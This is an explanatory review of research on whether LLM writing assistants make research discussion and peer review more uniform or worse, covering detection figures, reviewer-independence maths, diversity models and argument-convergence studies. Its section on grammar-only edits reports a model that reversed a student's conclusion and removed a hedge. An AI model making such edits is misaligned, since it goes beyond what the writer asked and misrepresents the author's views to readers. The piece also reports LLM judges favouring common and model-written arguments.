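# Do LLM writing assistants homogenize or degrade discussion in research communities?

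## What would a research community lose if its discussions became more alike?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes, edits and answers questions in ordinary language. LLMs came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many researchers now use one as a writing assistant to polish, edit, draft or comment on a text. Most choose among a handful of models, so researchers who have never met may be getting help from the same source. This raises a concern about homogenization, which means that different people's texts become less varied. Another concern is degradation, which means that discussions become worse at finding truth, either because more errors go uncorrected or because readers can no longer judge what an author believes and why.

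The term "writing assistant" covers several different jobs. Polishing means changing the wording of a person's text while trying to keep its content. In drafting, the model writes passages or whole texts, which a person then edits or posts. A researcher can also ask for hypotheses or likely objections before writing anything, or ask what is wrong with a finished paper. Bianchini and Coroama (2026) point out in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* that earlier AI tools in science mostly did one narrow task each, whereas LLMs help with everything from searching the literature to revising the manuscript. How much of the content comes from the model varies widely between these jobs. A polished paragraph should still carry its author's argument, while a review that a model wrote from the paper alone may contain no human judgment at all. People also slide from one use to another, for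 instance when someone asks for a grammar check and accepts a sentence that makes a weaker claim.

Before deciding whether to accept a paper, journals and conferences send it out for peer review, in which several researchers, often three, each report on its strengths and problems. They ask several because any one reader misses things. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) cites a 1990 study by Donald Fiske and Louis Fogg in which two reviewers of the same paper usually had no criticisms in common. Research forums do similar work after publication and without an editor. AI safety research, for example, gets much of its criticism on public sites such as LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and parts of the EA Forum, where an author posts an argument and anyone may object. Nobody assigns readers to check each step, so a mistake remains until someone happens to notice it.

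### Three kinds of sameness

Texts can become alike in style, in the claims they make, or in the problems they raise about other people's work.

Style is the easiest to observe. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tracked words that LLMs favour, such as "delves" and "potential". Before 2023, these words were much rarer in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers than in papers from countries where most people are. By 2025 they were almost equally common in both. That is a large convergence in vocabulary, but it doesn't show whether the papers' findings also became more similar. Claims can converge while style stays varied, as when twenty essayists with distinct voices all give the same two reasons for a policy. The problems people notice can also converge while their prose and verdicts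 differ. One reviewer may recommend acceptance and another rejection, although both looked only at the sample size and neither checked the proof.

*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) similarly divides diversity into language, perspective and reasoning, and argues that LLMs narrow all three. The distinction matters for a research community because uniform criticism does much more harm than uniform prose, which is dull and erases some clues about who is writing. If researchers all criticize work in the same way, they will miss the same mistakes every time.

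Discussions can become more alike without getting worse. If every author in a field adopted the same clear order of sections, papers would vary less, but readers would probably benefit. Conversely, an assistant that inserted a different false citation into each paper would make the literature worse without making the papers more alike.

### How researchers measure sameness and LLM use

Many studies in this area rely on embedding similarity. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content and wording get similar lists. Researchers treat two lists u and v as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports this score for reviews from the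 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. The average similarity was 0.811 between human reviews of the same paper and 0.470 between human reviews of different papers. The subject alone therefore affects the score a great deal, and wording affects it too. Because a high score cannot establish that two reviewers raised the same problem, Gusev instead extracted the individual criticisms and counted the shared ones. At ICLR, this critique overlap rose from 12.0% in the 2026 cycle to 21.3% in the 2027 cycle.

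An AI-text detector is a program that scores how likely it is that an LLM generated or heavily edited a text. Whoever runs it picks a threshold, and texts that score above it count as LLM-flagged. A flag is an estimate, and detectors can disagree badly. Gusev ran two of them on the ICLR 2027 reviews, setting each threshold so that only about one in a thousand reviews from before 2023 would exceed it. One detector flagged 62.7% of the reviews and the other 16.8%. Part of the problem is that a flag doesn't distinguish polishing from generation. The first detector flagged 39.5% of a set of human reviews that an LLM had only polished, and the second flagged far fewer.

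The best-known adoption figure comes from Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*. Pangram sells a detector whose newer version sorts texts into five levels, from fully human-written through light, medium and heavy AI editing to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 of about 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and more than half showed some AI involvement. ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs for spelling and grammar, but considered having one write the entire review a potential violation of its code of ethics.

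At ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, organizers assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned LLMs and others to one that allowed limited help. Kim, Deng and colleagues surveyed the reviewers afterwards for *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) and received 1,486 responses. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% said they had used an LLM anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a way it didn't allow. People tend to under-report rule-breaking even in anonymous surveys, so the true shares are probably higher.

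The most informative method for published papers is to estimate LLM use across a whole collection instead of judging texts one by one. Holzwarth and colleagues started from 379 words whose use had jumped since 2022. For example, they extrapolated the 2018–2022 trend to predict that "these" would appear in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, but found it in 50%. Without LLMs, 67% of abstracts would have lacked the word. Even if LLMs added it to every such abstract they were used on, a 17-point rise would require their use on at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%, of all abstracts. Repeating the calculation with groups of words gives higher and tighter bounds. For full papers, the estimate reached 89% in December 2025. In random passages of equal length, they found signs of LLM use in 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. This is some reason for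 concern, since authors interpret their results in the discussion section. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) reports similarly high use in astronomy, with 54% of papers in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026.

These last figures count papers in which a model played some part in the writing, so they do not measure how many papers a model wrote. Almost all the astronomers who declared their use said it was for grammar, clarity or language editing. So using models to polish prose has become normal in at least two sciences, while estimates of how many reviewers let a model judge the paper for them depend heavily on the detector.

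### What extra readers are worth

Why should anyone mind if three reviewers think alike, provided they think well? The usual answer is statistical. Suppose n reviewers each score a paper, and each score equals the paper's true quality plus an error. Let the errors average zero, with variance s², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two reviewers. The sum of the errors then has a variance made up of n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs². Dividing the sum by n to get the average score divides the variance by n², which leaves

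s² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With k fully independent reviewers the variance of the average would be s²/k. The two are equal when

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

so k is the effective number of independent judges. Three reviewers whose errors correlate at r = 0.1 count as 3/1.2 = 2.5 independent ones. At r = 0.5 they count as 3/2 = 1.5, so half the panel's work has gone to waste. Recruiting more reviewers does not help much, because k can never exceed 1/r: at r = 0.5, a hundred reviewers still count as slightly fewer than two. (These values of r are illustrations and not measurements of any real panel.)

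The formula also shows how much more accurate an assistant would have to make each reviewer to offset the lost independence. If it raised r from 0.1 to 0.5 in a panel of three, each reviewer's error variance would have to fall by 40% for the panel's average to be as accurate as before. A reviewer who would otherwise skim the paper in twenty minutes may improve that much with a good assistant, in which case the panel would be at least as accurate as before.

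Averaging makes sense for reviewers' scores but not for their criticisms, because only one reviewer needs to spot a fatal flaw. If each reviewer catches a given flaw 40% of the time, three independent reviewers will all miss it 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), while three copies of one reviewer will miss it 60% of the time, the same as one reviewer alone. To match the independent panel, the copied reviewer would need to catch the flaw 78.4% of the time, nearly twice as often. Real human panels fall between these extremes, since reviewers in one field share training and blind spots, and some flaws are hard for everyone to spot.

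### Models of groups that think alike

The most cited argument that variety can matter more than individual skill comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. An "agent" was a search rule made of three step lengths. An agent with the rule (1, 4, 11) looks one point ahead, then four, then eleven, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its three steps finds one. Agents in a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can improve on the current point. A group can therefore get stuck only where every member would get stuck alone.

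Hong and Page then compared the ten agents with the best individual records to ten agents drawn at random. With steps of up to 12 points, the random ten reached an average value of 94.53 and the best ten reached 92.56. The top performers tended to have similar rules, so they got stuck in the same places. In one typical run, the random agents scored about 1.5 points lower than the best ones individually but 1.5 points higher as a group. With groups of twenty, the random group's advantage shrank from about two points to one.

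They added a theorem that assumes no agent ever makes a solution worse, no agent always finds the best solution, every solution except the best can be improved by at least one agent, and one agent is better than all the others. Under these assumptions, if the population and groups are suitably large, a randomly drawn group outperforms an equally large group of the best individuals.

Thompson attacked both the theorem and the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, a 2014 article in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. The theorem is false as stated because it needs the further condition that no two solutions have the same value. With that condition added, it has almost no content. Thompson illustrates this with a die whose six faces stand for six distinct agents. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, and by assumption all six together always succeed. Throwing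 10,000 times and keeping the fifty best agents will instead give fifty copies of the single best agent, which by assumption sometimes fails and which gains nothing from working with its own copies. The assumptions alone therefore make the random fifty almost certain to win. Thompson also reran the simulation with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and each did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the experiment illustrates the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists had known about for decades.

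Later evidence mostly supports the critics. According to the replication in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, diversity may sometimes beat ability, but the models don't reliably show when. A purely random landscape is also an odd place to test expertise, because an agent can't use the quality of one solution to predict the quality of neighbouring solutions.

So Hong and Page do not show that a research community should prefer varied reviewers to good ones. A group does get stuck only where all its members do, but this more modest point needs no theorem. Thompson objected that algorithms, unlike people, can duplicate each other exactly, so ten copies of one algorithm set to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times. This made the theorem a poor description of ten employees, but it describes ten reviewers who paste the same paper into the same model somewhat better,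 although the model's answers vary from one run to the next and the reviewers may edit them.

Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who choose between methods without knowing which is better, and who learn from their own results and those of colleagues in their network. In some conditions, the community as a whole was more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results, because experiments are noisy. If the better method happens to do badly in early experiments and everybody hears about it, everybody may drop it, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. In a sparser network, some group that has not heard about those results keeps testing the method. However, less connected communities took longer to reach a correct conclusion.

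This result is also fragile, since *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that the benefit of fewer connections does not hold up when the model's parameters change. A more general version has held up better. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things that help groups, from individual stubbornness to noisy communication, work by keeping several solutions under consideration for a while before the group settles on one. An assistant that gives every newcomer to a topic the same summary of what the field believes could shorten that period. It is plausible that this would harm the group even if the summary were useful to each newcomer, but no one has shown this with Zollman's model.

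Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, ask why people would adopt a shared tool if it makes the group worse off. They imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm must take the next name on the same list, with the same mistakes, instead of getting an independent judgment of the remaining candidates from its own evaluator.

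They prove that, under two fairly mild conditions on the rankings, there is always some level of accuracy at which the algorithm is better than human evaluators but makes the firms' combined hiring worse. At that level, each firm does better by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together hire worse people than if both had kept their human evaluators. The proof starts from the accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do equally well with either method. Adopting the algorithm then gains the firm nothing but hurts the rival, which faces a stronger competitor for the good candidates. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate, each firm does strictly better by adopting it, but the pair still does worse than if both had used human evaluators.

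Reviewers could face a similar choice. A tired reviewer may well write a better report with an assistant, so every reviewer has a reason to use one, but the panel's reports may still cover less between them. The analogy is loose because two firms cannot hire the same person, while a criticism keeps some value when a second reviewer repeats it. The theorem also shows only that some range of accuracy is harmful, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm leaves everyone better off. In a related hiring model, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the possible loss and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume a single vendor, whereas researchers can choose among several LLMs, which would restore some independence if the models' criticisms and arguments differed enough.

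### When agreement is a good sign

A research community whose members never came to agree would be failing at research. Astronomy loses nothing, for example, when its papers all place the Sun at the centre of the solar system. Sourati and colleagues, though generally worried about homogenization, concede that too much diversity makes coordination and communication harder and that some standardization helps. Zollman's slower communities are also at a real disadvantage when a correct answer is urgent.

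Agreement between reviewers is stronger evidence when they reach it independently. Suppose a reviewer reports a certain flaw in 40% of the papers that have it and, mistakenly, in 10% of the papers that don't. One such report multiplies the odds that the flaw is real by four. A matching report from a second, equally accurate reviewer working independently raises the factor to sixteen. If both reviewers passed on the same model's verdict, the factor stays at four. An author or editor who reads two matching reports usually can't tell which happened.

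## Why do different language models make the same arguments?

Members of a research community who use different assistants keep some independence only if those assistants produce different arguments. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Argument Collapse*, using 195 debates from the *New York Times* series "Room for Debate", in which several invited people answer the same question in short essays, and 61 forums from the *Boston Review*, in which invited writers reply at greater length to a lead essay. People had written 1,039 essays for the *Times* debates and 448 for the *Boston Review* forums. Five LLMs (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) wrote 23,381 more.

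The models wrote essays under three conditions. In the plain condition, a model saw only the question. In the variety condition, it had to write as many essays as there were human respondents, all in one go, and make the essays' claims, support and structure as different as possible. In the guided condition, it received a sketch of one human respondent (their main argument, anonymized biography and tone) and wrote an essay from that person's point of view.

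Another LLM then extracted the main and supporting arguments from each essay and judged how far each pair from the same debate overlapped. On 100 pairs of main arguments, it agreed with each of two human annotators 93% of the time about whether the pair substantially overlapped. The annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time.

### Counting unique arguments

The main measure is the unique rate, the share of arguments in a group that no other member of the group also makes. Group size affects it, because an argument in a large group has more chances to find a match. Kim, Chang and colleagues therefore compare groups at an equal sample size m. For a group of N arguments, in which argument i matches dᵢ of the others, the unique rate is

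U = (1/N) Σᵢ C(N − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(N − 1, m − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term of the sum is the probability that a random sample containing argument i contains none of its matches.

Suppose five people write essays and two of them make the same argument. In the whole group (m = 5), the two matching essays score 0 and the other three score 1, so the rate is 3/5, or 60%. In samples of three, each matching essay can appear with six possible pairs drawn from the other four essays. Three of those pairs leave out its match, so it scores 1/2, and the rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/5, or 80%. The same essays therefore look more varied in smaller samples.

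### What the models wrote

In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments in the plain condition. The gap was slightly smaller in the *Boston Review* forums, where the rates were 78.6% and 18.4%, but the human rate was higher in 58 of the 61 forums. The models probably didn't produce this result by memorizing the debates, since the rates were 84.0% and 35.6% in the six most recent forums. All six appeared after Gemini's training cutoff, but only one is clearly later than the cutoffs of GPT and Claude, and the makers of the other two models don't disclose their cutoffs.

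The 3.4% figure shows that the five models' most common answers are nearly the same, but it understates the variety that someone would see by asking each model repeatedly. Each model answered every question several times, and the comparison used only one representative answer per model, taken from the middle of its most common cluster of answers. It left out any rarer arguments the model made on other attempts.

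One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models' representative answers were that people should keep the hygiene that prevents disease and stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same, while others wrote about religious purification or how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures. Across debates, 77% of the models' main arguments overlapped with something a person had written in the same debate, but the models made far fewer different arguments than people did.

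The models' essays also took a strong position less often than human essays did, at 63.4% compared with 76.1% on the 97 questions with two clear sides. This result is less certain, because the LLM that labelled the positions agreed with a human annotator on only 14 of 20 essays.

People who agree on a conclusion can still have different reasons for it, so Kim, Chang and colleagues also looked at 16 debates in which at least three people and all five models made the same main argument. In these debates, 41.0% of people's supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People more often cited a particular case, such as Hurricane Sandy, or a concrete measure, such as bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic. The models more often wrote that "research indicates" something or proposed a general framework.

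The measured size of this gap depends on what counts as a match. The lower rates below come from counting two arguments as the same if they strongly overlap, and the higher rates from counting them as the same only if they are equivalent.

| Essays compared | Unique, if strong overlap counts as a match | Unique, if only equivalence counts |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 41.0% | 94.9% |
| Five models, question only | 9.1% | 60.6% |
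| Five models, asked for variety | 22.9% | 81.0% |
| One model, guided by different people's positions | 18.4% | 72.7% |
| Five models, guided by the same person's position | 6.8% | 56.4% |

People are more varied than the models under both definitions, but under the stricter one, most of the models' supporting arguments are also unique. The models therefore seem to give closely related reasons rather than the same ones.

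The models' essays also had a more uniform structure. After a paragraph of support, models moved straight to a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for people, who were more likely to add further support. This is the least reliable of the measurements, because the model used to label each paragraph's role matched the human labels only about half the time.

### Earlier evidence for a "hivemind"

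*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) argues that models from different companies give similar answers. The researchers sent 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. The average embedding similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. For example, when asked for a metaphor about time, most models answered that time is a river.

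Those scores overstate how much the models converge. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, for example when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. In the original data, the share of same-request pairs above 0.8 was two to three times as high, so some convergence remains after the correction. Jiang and colleagues also collected no human answers to the same requests, so their study can't show whether models' answers are more alike than people's, and people have long compared time to a river too. *Argument Collapse* is stronger evidence because it counts arguments instead of relying on embeddings and includes human essays on the same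 questions.

### Where the sameness comes from

Developers build an assistant in stages, and variety could disappear at any of them. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning on example questions and answers then teaches it to respond like an assistant. In preference training, raters compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Finally, users reach the model through a chat format, often with standing instructions they never see.

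The most obvious explanation is shared pretraining data. If several companies train on much the same web pages, their models may learn the same ranking of arguments. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested part of this account on a small open base model. They fine-tuned it on general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics. The model then favoured one comparison for four of the five topics, a preference it must have acquired in pretraining. After they added one training example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It adopted the sandwich comparison only when the example was repeated five to seven times. When the added example used a comparison that the model already favoured, that comparison became much more common.

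So fine-tuning seems mainly to bring out preferences that the base model already has, although enough repetition can add new ones. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a case in which Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. The pretraining account is also incomplete, because Fortier and colleagues found in a preliminary check that how often a comparison appears in the pretraining text does not by itself predict which one a model favours. And an experiment on one model cannot show why models from different companies share a favourite. Jiang and colleagues suggest overlapping data, or training on text that other models generated, but they tested neither explanation.

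Preference training can make a shared favourite dominate. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they favour familiar text even when it is no better. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and used base models to calculate how predictable each answer was. The more predictable answers tended to get higher ratings for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues then write the reward for an answer as its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, with α measuring the bias. Preference training usually also penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, with a strength β. If several answers are equally good, the best policy under this reward gives each one a probability proportional to

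p^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

and p is its probability under the base model. Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1, which favours answers that were already common.

If three equally good arguments have base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, this training with γ = 3 (a value chosen for illustration) changes them to 78%, 17% and 5%. Two models that start from the same base probabilities would make the same argument 38% of the time before this training and 64% after it, without copying each other and without their arguments getting worse.

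Zhang and colleagues measured the raters' bias, but they derived the resulting loss of variety rather than measuring it. Studies that compare models after each stage of training suggest that preference training is only part of the cause. In the open models that Fortier and colleagues examined, answers were already very similar after fine-tuning, and later stages made them only slightly more so. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks several versions of the open model Olmo 3. One version, fine-tuned on the output of just two other models, lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning in fine-tuning and another 4% in preference training. A second version, fine-tuned on broader sources, lost 38% in fine-tuning and another 23% in preference training. Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety. The comparison is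 imperfect because the second version started from the first one's fine-tuned model, but it suggests that the choice of training examples affects when variety disappears.

Some of that variety was worth losing because it consisted of wrong answers. In one set of programming tasks, the removal of wrong answers accounted for more than 90% of the drop, but in mathematics more than half of the drop was a loss of variety among correct answers. A model can also converge on a wrong answer. On questions designed to tempt people into common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single answer, because the model kept repeating the misconception.

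The chat format itself also reduces variety. *The Price of Format* (2025) found less variety with structured chat templates than with simpler instructions, and Fortier and colleagues made a base model converge through prompting alone. But when Karouzos and colleagues removed part of the format by making reasoning models answer without their usual written reasoning, the answers stayed just as similar.

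Experiments that directly changed the fine-tuning examples and the prompt format show that both affect how varied a model's answers are. The evidence for an effect of raters' bias comes from measurements and mathematical analysis, while the effect of data shared between companies is still only inferred. Models also don't always lose variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some combinations of model and dataset give answers more varied than the texts they are supposed to resemble.

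### Evaluators that favour common arguments

Developers often replace human raters with an LLM judge or a reward model, a program trained on human preferences to score answers. Kim, Chang and colleagues tested six such evaluators on 102 debates that contained both shared and unique arguments. All six gave higher scores to essays with a shared argument. Among human essays, they preferred the one with the shared argument in 59% to 75% of debates, depending on the evaluator, and all but the lowest of these results were statistically significant. When a person and a model made equivalent arguments, five of the six evaluators favoured the model's essay in at least 89% of debates. The sixth, a reward model for creative writing, showed no clear preference.

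If developers train on these scores, the training will further encourage the next models to repeat common arguments. Arguments that several people make independently may be better on average, so the scores do not prove that evaluators penalize originality. An evaluator that rated argument quality on 15 criteria also favoured the shared arguments, though by less than the reward models trained on general preferences. A separate finding gives reason to distrust automatic scores on contested questions. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings per answer and found that reward models and LLM judges tracked the average rating less well when the raters disagreed with each other.

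### How far asking for variety helps

Researchers can ask a model for unusual arguments to avoid the standard answer, and this works up to a point. In the variety condition, the unique rate within a single model's essays ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini, compared with 62% for the people in the same debates. But a typical model covered only about half of the distinct human arguments, and even Gemini, whose essays were by far the most varied, covered 55%. Much of the added variety was arguments that no person in the debate had made, some of which may be good.

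Pooling about 27 essays per debate from all five models raised the coverage of about five people's arguments to 73.9%. The pool included 98.1% of the arguments made by several people but only 67.8% of those made by one person. An assistant is therefore least likely to supply an objection that only one member of a community would think of.

Zhang and colleagues propose a more specific request, called verbalized sampling. The user asks for, say, five answers with the probability of each, which pushes the model to describe a range of answers instead of giving the one it gives most often. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request. But the probabilities may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method does about as well as asking for many answers at once, or worse. On simple questions with many correct answers,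 GPT-4o gave 92.8% of the correct answers in up to 100 attempts when asked for many at once, and 87.2% with verbalized sampling.

Giving the model a persona changes the wording more than the ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, which nearly tripled one embedding-based measure of diversity. The effective number of distinct ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. In the guided condition of *Argument Collapse*, one model wrote on behalf of different people, using their positions, biographies and tone, but its supporting arguments were still less than half as likely to be unique as the people's own.

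Other methods change the model itself. *PRISM* (2026) trains it to produce varied samples on demand and reports that this preserves a wider range of solutions in mathematics and programming. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds special markers in training that steer the model towards different kinds of answers. A researcher with an ordinary subscription cannot retrain the model, so these methods are of little use to them.

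### From five models to a community

*Argument Collapse* studied five models answering alone, not a community of people using them. Researchers bring notes, data and half-formed objections to an assistant, and they reject some of what it offers. The study's guided condition comes closest to this, but it left out the writers' own reasons, which a researcher with a draft would supply. The results therefore apply best to someone who asks for arguments before having any, and they provide little evidence about polishing a draft. Experiments on writers are needed to find out whether assistants change what people argue in their own essays.

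The human benchmark may also be too high, because editors who invite five people to a debate have every reason to choose people who disagree and to avoid repetitive essays. Five researchers from one subfield, who have read the same papers and attend the same workshops, would probably overlap more. A fairer comparison would use people drawn at random from the community being studied. This could shrink the gap considerably, but the human rate would have to fall from 65.3% to nearly zero for the gap to disappear.

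Public debate also differs from research, and Kim, Chang and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to research writing. But they cite a similar finding by Wen and colleagues. When LLMs proposed research ideas for an automated AI safety project, the ideas converged on a narrow set across models and prompts.

Finally, an unusual argument can be a bad one, and *Argument Collapse* did not measure quality. In the cleanliness debate, one person argued that rules in suburban life are futile because peace comes from accepting life's messiness. Only one of the five models produced anything similar when asked for variety, but a reader who wanted an answer to the question may not miss that argument. In a debate about overcrowded national parks, however, one of the four human writers made the specific and sensible suggestion to raise entrance fees to reduce crowding and pay for overdue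 maintenance. None of the five models suggested this.

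## Does an assistant change what a writer argues?

LLMs writing on their own make similar arguments, but a person writing with one can ignore its suggestions. To measure how much an LLM still influences what people argue, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 native English speakers living in the United States to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to write alone and 55 to write with GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked.

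Abdulhai and colleagues divided the 55 people who used the LLM into 28 light users and 27 heavy users. Light users said the model had generated less than 40% of their text, and their chat transcripts supported this. Another LLM classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among the heavy users than in the group that wrote alone. This is a relative increase. For example, if 40% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

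The study randomly assigned access to the model, but people chose how much to rely on it. Those with no firm view about money and happiness may have been more likely to let the model write, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. A randomized comparison would be between all 55 people with access and the 45 without. If the light users were neutral as often as the people who wrote alone, the increase across the whole assisted group would be only about 34%, which could easily happen by chance in a study of this size.

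Still, the model probably contributed some of the neutrality. In *Argument Collapse*, essays written entirely by models also took a strong position less often than human essays did. In the happiness study, heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote alone rated theirs. The heavy users' essays relied more on statistics and expert opinion, and used about half as many pronouns. Yet heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as everyone else, so dissatisfaction is unlikely to make them stop using the model.

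A neutral essay can be as good as one that takes a side. "It depends" may well be the right answer about money and happiness, and it is the right answer to many research questions. Neutrality does harm when it hides a view the writer holds, because readers then can't challenge it.

### When the writer asks only for edits

Most researchers who declare their use of a model say they only have it polish their English. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this kind of use on 86 essays for or against self-driving cars, which university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to expanding the essay, so they could compare each model's revision with the student's.

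Abdulhai and colleagues used embeddings to measure how revision changed students' essays. The students' own revisions moved the essays a short distance in many different directions. The models' revisions generally moved them further, and in much the same direction whichever model made them. In the examples they give, the models' edits made the essays more neutral or more favourable to self-driving cars.

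One student wrote that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude, asked to revise the grammar, reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also removed "perhaps" and added that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". These changes turned the student's doubt about whether the cars were worth having into a complaint about timing. The new sentence also no longer makes sense, because a reason in favour of the cars now leads to a conclusion against them.

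Abdulhai and colleagues give examples of such reversals but don't count how many essays changed their conclusion. The average change also depended heavily on what the models received. When the models corrected grammar without seeing the expert's comments, the essays moved by only 0.010 to 0.013 on one embedding scale. With the comments, Gemini and GPT moved the essays by 0.033 and 0.042. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with the request to fix the grammar. The "minimal" edits moved the essays several times as far as the grammar edits did, but the prompt for them told the model to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which is a poor way to ask for a light edit.

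A larger study reached a more reassuring conclusion about meaning. For *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite human texts from before ChatGPT, including 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts. They used neutral prompts, such as requests to rephrase the text or improve its grammar. In 87% of cases, the embedding similarity between the original and the rewrite was above 0.95.

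The texts did become more similar in style. Sourati and colleagues gave each text a complexity score, an average of five features such as the variety of its vocabulary and the distance between grammatically related words. Where rewriting significantly reduced the variance of these scores across texts, it did so by 21% to 50%. Not every combination of model and prompt had this effect. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, their variance rose by about 23%, although the increase fell just short of statistical significance in the main test.

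The variance of these scores has also fallen in published texts. Sourati and colleagues analysed about 80,000 computer science abstracts from 2018 to 2024 and found that the decline began before ChatGPT's release and sped up afterwards. A rise in the share of texts flagged by an AI-text detector predicted a later fall in variety in the abstracts and in a large collection of Reddit stories, but not in local news articles.

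The two studies disagree about whether meaning survives an edit partly because they measured it differently. A reversal like the one in the self-driving car essay changes only a few words, so the two versions would probably still have very similar embeddings. Sourati and colleagues also checked 20 pairs of texts by hand, and four members of the team rated almost all of them as differing only in minor ways. But these were Reddit stories, which seldom have a thesis that an edit could reverse. Abdulhai and colleagues used opinion essays and gave the models comments that invited changes of substance. They also looked at whether the edits moved the essays in a common direction, which a comparison of each text with its own rewrite cannot show.

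The studies are therefore compatible. A polished text usually keeps its subject and most of its content, but the edit can change a conclusion or remove a hedge, which may be what other researchers most need to get right. Neither study shows how often this happens in practice, because both used the models' edits unchanged, while a careful author would compare the versions and reject an edit that reversed a sentence's meaning. The models in both studies are also well behind the best assistants of late 2026, which may be better at preserving content.

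### More varied words and less varied ideas

A writer who checks an edit can catch a changed sentence, but it is much harder to notice that many people's texts have become more similar. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements from 372,793 college applicants, some written before the release of ChatGPT and some after. The later statements used a wider variety of words, but the ideas within each statement were less varied, and the statements were more similar to each other in theme.

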